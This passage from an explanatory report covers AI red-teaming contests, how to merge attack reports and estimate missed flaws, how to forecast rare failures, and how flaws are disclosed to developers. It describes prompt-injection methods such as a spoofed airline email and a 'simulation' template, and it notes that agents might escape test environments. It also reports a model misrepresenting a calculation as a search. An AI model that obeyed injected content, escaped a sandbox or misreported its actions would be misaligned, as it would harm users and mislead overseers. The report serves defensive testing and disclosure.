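A buyer can therefore be fairly confident that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted these attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it did so by both methods and by a wide margin. The contest is only weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0%, is safer than Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.3%. Anthropic also proposed the contest and advised on its design. Anonymous model names make it hard to favour a sponsor's models in the judging, but a developer's models may do better in scenarios that resemble their training.

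An organiser who mainly wants to rank models can equalise the effort spent on each by assigning participants to them. *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, from the mobile phone industry association GSMA, used 25-minute sessions in which every participant rotated through every model. Three randomly chosen human judges then voted on each result.

Rotating testers through the models spreads effort and skill evenly, and randomising the order also evens out the effect of practice. But nobody has time for a difficult attack. In Gray Swan's first contest, according to its chief executive, some open models were broken within minutes, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic usually took many hours. In a 25-minute session, the stronger models might all have looked unbreakable. An organiser could use a rotation to compare models first, then let participants spend as long as they like on whichever they choose.

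### Exercises built for breadth

These contests reward people for breaking a system repeatedly. Other exercises recruit ordinary people with different lives, hoping they will notice different problems. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three such exercises that Humane Intelligence organised in late 2024. They argue that the people on developers' teams are often too alike and rely on the developer's categories of harm, which may not match what users would complain about.

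The first exercise was part of a NIST pilot called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tested three language models in everyday roles, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. These tasks let people without technical training take part, and they test whether a system follows the rules of its job, even when breaking a rule, such as by revealing a spoiler, poses little security threat.

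The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a security conference that October. Two teams attacked office software from four companies that had applied to take part. They looked for six kinds of risk from a NIST list and also assessed whether the list was a useful guide for red-teaming. Few organisers check this, but if testers keep finding problems that don't fit the list, the organiser has probably been looking for the wrong things.

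Choosing the second team by score makes it better at attacking, but risks losing the variety that justified open recruitment. Kennedy and colleagues say their team still came from a wide range of backgrounds and disciplines. An organiser could ensure this variety by taking the best few people from each background instead of the best 30 overall.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence ran the third exercise, which looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Participants joined in person or online. The results supplied material for new automated tests, which the Singaporean government is developing further.

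Judging is harder here than in Gray Swan's contests. A program can check whether an agent deleted a calendar, but whether a joke about a wedding is insulting depends on where the reader lives. The organiser therefore needs judges from each country, and they may apply different standards. If more answers are judged biased in one language, the model may be worse in that language, or the judges for that language may be stricter. Having several judges score the same answers in translation would help to show which is true, though translation may remove what made an answer insulting.

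Kennedy and colleagues' paper gives no figures for how many problems these groups found that a small expert team would have missed, so the case for breadth rests mostly on argument, along with examples such as the Farsi errors that Roya Pakzad found in GPT-4. The case is strongest for harms that depend on language and custom. A broad group of Hindi speakers would be better suited to finding local scams that fool the email assistant than to finding a gap in how the booking tools exchange data.

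### The October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 competition in indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes and that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November.

The rules now require a person to direct each agent under test. Anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't is barred from that contest and future ones. In 2025, the rules banned automated tools for fairness. The new requirement also addresses the possibility that a capable agent might break out of the test environment, a danger that hardly existed with chatbots. Gray Swan attacks its simulated environments itself, has outsiders do the same, and monitors agents for signs of escape.

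Requiring a person for every agent makes testing safer but limits its scale. An attacker with a script can run thousands of agents unattended, and GPT-Red has found working attacks in far more contest scenarios than people did. A contest of this kind should therefore run alongside automated testing, which an organiser can do in a closed environment.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public platform has guardrails. The company tests some models without them in private contests, where it vets participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. If "guardrails" includes the filters that Dziemian and colleagues had asked developers to turn off, the new contest will be more informative about deployed systems, but its success rates won't be comparable with the earlier ones.

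The participants are changing too. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The platform's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he thinks it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people interested.

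The relaunch tries to bring in beginners with easier challenges between major contests, training certificates and a route into paid testing. Gray Swan had already announced weekly practice challenges in June 2025. Training beginners can make up for some of the people who leave, but it also makes results harder to compare from year to year. If success rates fall in the next contest, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have stopped entering. To tell which, an organiser could include the same old model in every contest. If success rates against that model also fall, the attackers have probably become weaker.

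## Merging the findings and estimating what was missed

When the testing of the email assistant ends, the company has reports from the security firm, the university lab and the bounty hunters. It has to decide how many different flaws they describe before it can estimate how many the testers missed.

### When two reports describe the same flaw

Suppose four of the reports are about a user's passport scan:

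- An email that poses as an airline gets the assistant to forward the scan.
- The same email still works with one word changed.
- An email that poses as a notice from the assistant's developer gets the scan.
- A calendar invitation that poses as a message from the airline gets it too.

The number of flaws depends on the rule for merging reports:

| Reports match if they share | Which reports match | Number of flaws |
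|---|---|---|
| The text | None | 4 |
| The method | The three that pose as an airline | 2 |
| The cause | All four, because the assistant obeys instructions in outside material | 1 |
| The repair | Depends on the repair | 1 or 2 |

If the company makes the assistant ask the user before sending any document, that one fix covers all four reports. If it filters incoming emails instead, the calendar invitation attack still works and needs a separate fix.

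A developer that pays for reports would ideally merge those that the same repair would fix, because repairs are what it wants from the reports, but nobody knows the repair when a report arrives. Merging by cause is easier for ordinary software, where two reports may lead to the same line of code. A language model's failures can rarely be traced to such a line, so people who merge attacks on models mostly compare the attacks' texts or methods.

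In the 2026 indirect prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if someone had already used exactly the same text on the same model in the same scenario. They compared MD5 hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text, so a copy with one comma changed counted as a different attack. This left 8,648 successes in the published total, and one text that worked on nine models could add nine to it.

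They also grouped the attacks by method. A language model wrote more than 150,000 descriptions of the strategies used in each attempt. Software and then people reduced these to 27 strategies, such as fake error messages and claims of urgency. The average attempt used about four of them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes grouping successful attacks from the 2025 contest by similarity. Software turned each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts got similar numbers. It then linked pairs of attacks that targeted different behaviours and scored above 0.9 for similarity, where 1 is the maximum. Attacks joined by a chain of links formed a cluster. One attack, a template with a blank for the harmful task, worked on 58% of all behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Exact matching would count every way of filling in the blank as a separate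 attack.

Dziemian and colleagues made similar clusters with a lower threshold of 0.8 and kept those that covered at least three scenarios. Five clusters remained, containing 117 attacks. The contest's results can therefore be counted as 8,648 successes, 27 strategies or five widely reusable templates, but none of these is a count of flaws.

Clustering attacks by similarity can introduce errors. If attack A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. Embeddings also reflect wording more than mechanism, so a trick and its Hindi translation may end up in different clusters. Organisers should have people read a sample of pairs from just above and just below the similarity threshold.

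### Estimating how many flaws remain

In capture-recapture, ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick et al., who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch.

Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in the email assistant, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 24 flaws are 40% of the total:

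total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain.

The estimate is rough even if all its assumptions hold. The Chapman formula, a version that works better with small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives (31 × 25 / 13) − 1, or about 59 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 42 to 75, so the teams may have found every flaw or missed more than 30.

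Capture-recapture requires the organiser to know how many flaws each team found alone and how many both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains. Bounties that pay only the first finder are a poor source of these numbers. Hunters have little reason to report a flaw that someone else has probably reported, so the recorded overlap is too small and the estimate of missed flaws is too high. Teams that work separately for a fixed fee and report every flaw they find, even likely duplicates, give better data.

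**Good-Turing estimation** needs only one list of successful attacks. Suppose testers make 200 successful attacks, the organiser sorts them into kinds, and 12 kinds contain only one attack. The chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%.

We can see why by shuffling the 200 attacks and looking at the last one. There is a 6% chance that it is one of the 12 whose kind appears only once, in which case its kind is missing from the other 199. The chance that a 201st attack is of a new kind is about the same, provided that it comes from the same testers working in the same way.

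*The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted applied this sort of reasoning to words Shakespeare never used in his known works. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species. According to *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), people have less often connected such estimates to the risks of deploying machine learning.

The 6% is a probability, so it doesn't measure how many kinds of flaw the testers missed. They may have missed one kind that accounts for 6% of successful attacks, or sixty kinds that each account for 0.1%.

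The estimate also depends on how the organiser merges reports. If every different combination of text, model and scenario in the 2026 contest counts as a separate kind of attack, each of the 8,648 successes is the only one of its kind and the estimate is 100%. If the kinds are the 27 strategies, even the rarest had about 18 successes, so the estimate is 0%. Neither figure is useful, because a new combination may be an old trick, or even an old text pasted into another model, and a fixed list of 27 strategies has no place for a new strategy. The best rule is to merge two attacks when a developer would learn nothing new from the second.

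One busy participant can distort the estimate too. Suppose 100 of the 200 attacks are one person's variations on a method that others also used. If the organiser counts those 100 as a single attack, 101 attacks remain and the estimate doubles to about 12%.

### How overlap misleads

Capture-recapture goes wrong when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the assistant has 20 easy flaws, which each team finds with probability 0.9, and 80 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.1. On average:

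| Flaws | True number | Found by each team | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 20 |
| Hard | 80 | 8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| All together | 100 | 26 | 17 | 40 |

Together the teams find 35 different flaws, so the company would conclude that about five remain. In fact, 65 remain. Nearly all the shared flaws are easy to find, so the large overlap shows only that both teams searched thoroughly for easy flaws. If both teams relied on the same automated attacker, their findings would overlap even more, and the estimated total would be close to the number already found.

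Suppose the second team used a different method, one that found each flaw, easy or hard, with probability 0.26. It would still find 26 flaws on average, but only about seven (26 × 0.26 = 6.76) would be on the first team's list. The estimate would then be 26 × 26 / 6.76 = 100, which is correct.

Methods can also differ too much, which inflates the estimate. If the second team found the easy flaws with probability 0.1 and the hard ones with probability 0.3, it would again find 26 flaws but share only 4.2 with the first team, and the estimate would be 161. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* discusses a real case in which one search looked for citations by label and another by name. Authors need only one of the two, so just 21.4% of the citations by label also turned up by name, which inflated the estimated total. An organiser who hires one team for emails and another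 for booking tools should expect the same problem.

**Estimating easy and hard flaws separately.** The table's separate estimates for easy and hard flaws are right only on average. It has two teams sharing an average of 0.8 hard flaws, but in practice the number shared is always a whole number. If the teams find eight each and share one, the estimate is 64. If they share two, it is 32, and if they share none, which happens about 45% of the time, the basic formula divides by zero. The organiser also has to sort flaws into easy and hard without looking at how many teams found each one, because the estimate depends on that overlap. The hours a tester spent on each flaw might be a reasonable guide.

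**More teams.** With several teams, the organiser can use the flaws that few of them found to estimate how many none of them found. If *k* teams search, *f*₁ is the number of flaws that exactly one team found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found, one form of a formula by the statistician Anne Chao puts the number missed at about:

(*k* − 1)/*k* × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Five teams like the two in the example would find about 53 flaws, with 26 on only one list and six on exactly two. The formula adds 4/5 × 26²/12, or about 45, for a total of 98, which is close to the true 100.

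Chao's result is a lower bound, because flaws that almost nobody can find are unlikely to appear in the counts. Another 100 flaws, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being found by any given team, would hardly change the estimate. Five good teams are also expensive. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) identifies the need for many inspectors as a main problem with existing ways of predicting defects.

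**Planted flaws.** Planted flaws, described earlier as a way to attract testers, can also measure how thorough the testers are. Suppose the company plants 20 flaws in a test copy of the assistant, and testers find 15 of them along with 45 real flaws. The testers seem to find 75% of the flaws, so the total number of real flaws is about 45/0.75 = 60. With only 20 planted flaws, this estimate is rough, and the total could be anywhere from about 50 to 90.

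This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If testers find real flaws half as often as planted ones, the total is 120 instead of 60. Also, the company can plant only the kinds of flaw it has thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that testers found the other kinds. It could reduce this problem by having an outside group design the planted flaws, or by putting back old flaws that took a long time to find.

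### Reading the discovery curve

An organiser can also plot discoveries against attempts. If testers are running out of flaws, later attempts succeed less often and the curve flattens. In the 2026 contest, successes against each model kept rising in a roughly straight line, but participants could still have been running out of new ideas.

The most widely used template in that contest, which Dziemian and colleagues call "Holodeck", tells the agent that it is inside a simulation and gives it a fake control panel. One person submitted all 63 of its successes, which were nearly identical and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Although each adds a success to the chart, a developer would learn much less from the 63rd than from the first.

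The lines for some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. A single discovery can therefore produce a long run of successes, and a line may stay straight because increasingly skilful reuse offsets a falling rate of discovery. Dziemian and colleagues say it is unclear how to deduplicate attempts by people who always follow one strategy, and they left those attempts in the data.

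A curve of distinct kinds of attack against total successes is more informative. The Good-Turing estimate is the slope at the end of that curve. In the example with 200 attacks, the slope is 6%, so if the testers carry on as before, the next 50 successes should reveal at most about three new kinds. Hiring different testers or adding a new feature can make the curve steep again.

Before relying on the slope, the organiser should repeat every attack that is the only one of its kind, since it may have succeeded by luck or because of a judge's mistake. If six of the 12 turn out to be mistakes, the estimate falls from 6% to about 3%.

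### Forecasting rare failures

A developer worried about a particular failure may want to know how often it will happen among millions of users. Researchers have recently developed several ways to forecast this from much smaller tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a prompt that fails once may still work one time in a million. They measure this probability for each test prompt and look at the most dangerous ones. The worst of 100,000 prompts is usually more dangerous than the worst of 1,000, and extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests how fast the record should grow. In their model, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion. With invented numbers:

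| Number of prompts | Chance that the most dangerous one works | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (10⁻²·⁶⁷) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step. The real method fits a line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, they report that 86% were within a factor of ten. The average error in the main test was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses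 must have been very large.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. The forecasts also depend on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. The email assistant's developer could use them to estimate what would happen over 100,000 more emails like those already tested, but not what would happen if an attacker read the replies and devised a better attack.

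*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, whatever their wording. The method alters the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, samples from that version, and corrects for the change. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, each such answer counts as one hundredth. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

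The same study shows that testers may learn little about one prompt from the result for another. Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the question in 25 ways, without trying to make it a jailbreak, and for one version the chance was 28%. Their method needs the model's weights, so outside testers can use it on a closed model only if the developer gives them deep access.

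Attackers can also send the same request many times. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) try each harmful request 100 times, then forecast how many will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. They assume that the requests' true success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, because extrapolating from each request's observed rate would imply that a request that failed 100 times can never succeed. The share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* attempts then falls in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α is estimated from the data.

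For example, if 40% of requests have still failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast share after 1,000 attempts is 40% × (100/1,000)^0.3, or about 20%. In tests with three attack methods and two models, these forecasts missed the true success rate by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

That accuracy applies to a fixed attack method, model, judge and set of requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that a single beta curve fitted badly in a later test, because some requests succeeded almost every time and many others rarely did. The same mixture of easy and hard targets misleads capture-recapture. Forecasts also depend on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, but 50% of the time with a stricter judge.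 A forecast based on the weaker check would have counted that judge's mistakes as successful attacks.

OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave with ordinary users (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate in the simulation is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations.

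The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time and tests built from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many of the rates hardly changed.

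The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real system closely enough. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and they found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have caught it before that release. This is like testing the search with one planted flaw, and a fairly common one, so it is little help in estimating how many rarer problems the search would miss.

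Outside testers can use a weaker version of the method. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose to a factor of 2.44.

Simulation is least useful for the rarest failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't show how a model will use powers it didn't have then. If a company starts letting its email assistant pay bills, past conversations won't show what the assistant does with a fake invoice.

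## Disclosing flaws to developers, other testers and the public

Suppose the university lab finds that an email made to look like it came from an airline can get the company's email assistant to forward a user's passport scan. The developer needs to know about the attack so it can repair the flaw, and other developers need to know if the same attack works on their assistants. Users may want to know before they store a passport scan where an assistant can reach it. But anyone who learns of the attack might leak it or use it.

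Software companies and security researchers usually handle flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and then tells the public after an agreed delay. The FLARE-AI study by Longpre and colleagues describes how the security community developed this practice over three decades. US civilian agencies must now have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a disclosure process.

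### The path of a report

The lab's report would go through six steps:

1. The lab writes up the flaw. The developer needs the exact email, the assistant's response, the date and the model version. It also needs to know how the lab reached the model, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product.
2. The developer confirms receipt, so both sides know when any deadline starts.
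3. The developer's staff triage the report. They try to reproduce the attack, check whether they already know about it, and decide how serious it is and who should fix it.
4. The lab or the developer warns others who may be affected, such as competitors and companies that build products on the same model.
5. The developer repairs the assistant, and ideally the lab tests the repair.
6. The lab, the developer or both publish an account of the flaw.

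Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find flaws report nothing, or tell only one of the affected developers. At a 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI helped to organise, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described his process as "write research paper, upload to arXiv". He said that a flaw in a model other companies use through an API also affects their products, and that it is unclear whom to tell.

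Triage also depends on whether and when the reporter plans to publish. If a tester plans to publish within days, its report should go to the front of the queue. Yet of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues studied, only Google's and CERT's collect this information. CERT is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

### How behavioural flaws differ from software bugs

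An attack on a language model may work only some of the time, unlike a missing password check, which lets in anyone who tries. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful contest attacks on the same models, those against Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time, while those against some other models worked less often. If an attack works 5% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close a valid report. The lab should therefore report how many times it tried the attack and how many of those attempts worked.

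Flaws become harder to reproduce over time. Most people use AI models as online services, and the developer can change the model without users noticing. After a repair, an outsider may be unable to show that the flaw existed, so testers should keep dated records of their conversations with the model.

**Severity** is also harder to judge. Software companies commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw by factors such as the access an attacker needs. For a jailbreak, it also matters whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks, based on how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The Fable 5 bypass that Amazon's researchers found might get a low rating for capability,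 because weaker models could reproduce its results.

A scale for rating jailbreaks won't help much with a model that flatters its users or spreads subtle misinformation. These faults may look minor in one conversation but do serious harm across millions of conversations. After academics pointed this out, Longpre and colleagues gave their form separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society.

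**Deciding when a behavioural flaw is fixed** may take negotiation. A programmer can add a missing password check and confirm that it works. If a developer cuts the success rate of the airline email from 30% to 1%, the flaw is much less dangerous but remains, and a differently worded email may succeed more often. The lab and the developer should agree early on which variations they will test and what success rate they will accept.

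Developers and testers may disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. Longpre and colleagues describe one way to settle this, used in an exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. Participants received documents stating what the model was for, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently. A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, gives malicious users meaningful help towards near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible fix. The most severe jailbreaks are included. Transluce generally tells developers about these vulnerabilities before telling the public. For behavioural flaws such as flattery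 or manipulation, it decides case by case.

The requirement for a feasible fix could exclude some dangerous attacks. Developers can block a particular injected email, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. If the lab's email showed a general weakness that the developer couldn't repair, it might not count as a security vulnerability under this definition, even though it exposed people's passports. Transluce would then have to decide separately whether to give the developer advance notice.

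### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues compared the 12 reporting systems by what they accept, what information they collect and what happens to a report afterwards. AI developers run some of the systems, and security organisations and incident databases run most of the others. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. These included nine people from AI developers, 14 academics and three people from bounty platforms. The study identifies five problems:

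- **Reporters don't know where to go.** Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about bodies such as CERT.
- **The systems accept different things and classify them differently.** Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty programme.
- **The forms collect inconsistent information.** One OpenAI form has seven fields, while a form from the research organisation MITRE has 53. Most systems collect the model's name but have no standard field for its version or how the reporter reached it.
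- **Reports rarely reach everyone affected.** Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.
- **Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess.** A tester who discovers that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material could break the law by saving or sending the evidence.

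FLARE-AI is a single open-source form intended to connect the existing systems. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and blocks an ordinary submission. The other two answers determine which questions follow. About six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

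The reporter can then download the report or send it to several recipients at once. If the reporter names three affected models, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to their developers and to relevant security bodies and incident databases. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can load it into their own systems. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, which leaves control with the reporter and avoids creating a central collection of unrepaired flaws that hackers could steal.

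The form is a compromise between the reporters consulted, who wanted fewer questions, and the recipients, who wanted more detail. A developer that receives only the answers to the required questions may still have to ask the lab for more information before it can reproduce the attack.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. Their early evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. The team then fixed problems the participants pointed out, such as unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. The sessions are evidence that researchers can complete the form, but these participants were invited to try it. Others will first have to find out that it exists, which was one of the problems with the older systems.

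Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, but a recipient can still ignore a report. Easier reporting could also make triage harder, and security researchers warned the team that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. A useful trial would be to send similar reports through FLARE-AI and existing forms, then compare how many receive a reply and how long repairs take.

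Most of the experts worked in North America or Europe. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, and it doesn't yet cover flaws that spread when one company builds on another's model or training data.

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would sort flaw reports and send them to the affected organisations. Its staff could follow up with developers that didn't reply and identify other companies using the same model that the tester had missed. But someone would have to fund the centre, and competing companies would have to trust it.

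### When one attack works on many systems

After the 2025 agent contest, its organisers tested whether attacks that had broken one model would also work on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports three patterns:

- Attacks that broke stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to work on many others.
- Models from the same developer had similar weaknesses.
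- Weaker models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks that participants had developed against many different models.

The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. The template with a blank for the harmful task worked on over half of all behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on 33% with each of Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A tester who found it while attacking Gemini and told only Google would have left at least two other companies exposed.

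The 2026 contest produced a similar pattern. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which may have made transfer look more common.

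A tester who breaks one of the strongest models should therefore suspect that many others are vulnerable. An attack that works only on a weak model gives the developers of the strongest ones less reason to worry. The lab could check whether other assistants are vulnerable by sending its airline email to test accounts on them, if their terms allow it. But each check puts the attack on another company's servers.

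When thousands of software products share a flawed component, companies can check their products for it. Two AI models may also share a weakness because their developers trained them in similar ways, but nobody has a list of the models with that weakness.

### Who received the contest attacks

Dziemian and colleagues dealt with transfer by sharing the 2026 contest data in tiers:

| Recipient | What it receives |
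|---|---|
| AI developers that were partners in the contest | Attacks on their own models and on open models |
| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the attacks |
| The public | The test environments, and 95 attacks that broke a Qwen model but no closed model |

The organisers also offer to test models on their full benchmark of 2,679 attacks, so a developer can learn how often its model fails without seeing attacks that worked against a competitor's model.

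This arrangement limits the damage from a leak at any one company, but it withholds some of the most useful attacks from other developers. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also work well on other developers' models, yet OpenAI would receive them only if they had also broken one of its own models or an open one. It receives the attacks on open models, but these are less likely to work on its strongest models. The government institutes have the full dataset and could warn a developer about an attack in another company's share.

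The public tier protects closed models better than open ones. Anyone can use the 95 published attacks against someone who runs that Qwen model, and its developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. The organisers' decision to publish them is still reasonable if attackers could easily find such attacks themselves, since they can practise on an open model as much as they like. Publication also gives researchers outside large companies real examples to study.

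### Whether to tell ten developers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lab's airline email works on assistants from ten developers. There is a 2% chance each week that a hostile user discovers the attack independently, and a developer needs eight weeks to repair its assistant after learning of the attack.

If nobody tells a developer about the attack for a year, the chance that a hostile user discovers it in that time is:

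1 − 0.98⁵² = 65%

If the lab tells all ten at once, each is exposed to rediscovery for only eight weeks. But each might also leak the attack before the repairs are finished. If the chance of a leak is 1% per developer, and any leak reaches hostile users, the risk to each developer is:

1 − 0.98⁸ × 0.99¹⁰ = 23%

Telling everyone is much safer here. Silence becomes safer only if each developer's chance of leaking is above about 8.5%, the point at which the risk from ten possible leaks equals the risk from the 44 extra weeks of exposure.

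The answer depends heavily on how quickly hostile users would find the attack:

| Weekly chance of rediscovery | Risk if nobody is told for a year | Risk if all ten are told | Chance of a leak per developer above which silence is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 65% | 23% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 61% | 37% |

Nobody knows how often hostile users find the same flaws as testers, but overlap between testers gives some idea. In the 2026 contest, nine people submitted versions of a template that began with harmless content, such as a job application, and then added malicious commands. The other four widely reusable templates each came from one person. Hostile users would probably find the first template sooner than the others, though some of the nine may have learned it from the same source.

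The calculation probably overstates the risk of telling developers, because a leak the day before a repair would do little harm. But a developer that needs six months instead of eight weeks would be exposed to leaks and rediscovery for longer. The calculation also covers only a year, while an unrepaired attack remains dangerous for as long as people use the vulnerable models. The case for silence is therefore weaker if those models will stay in use for several years.

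**Sharing between competitors.** Now suppose the lab tells only one developer, which then decides whether to warn the other nine:

| Who knows | Risk to the first developer | Risk to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first developer | 16% | 65% |
| All ten, immediately | 23% | 23% |
| The first developer, then the others after eight weeks | 16% | 35% |

If the first developer warns the others immediately, it lowers each competitor's risk by 42 percentage points but raises its own by seven, because any of them might leak the attack before it has repaired its own assistant. It therefore has a selfish reason to stay silent until the repair is finished. Waiting would not add to its own risk in this example, but it would leave the others exposed for eight more weeks. The lab can avoid this conflict by telling all ten developers itself.

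Developers that want to warn each other may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate collaboration on AI security. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that US states can already let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Simply warning another developer about an email seems less likely to raise antitrust problems than agreeing to delay products until everyone has repaired the flaw.

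### Publishing early, later or never

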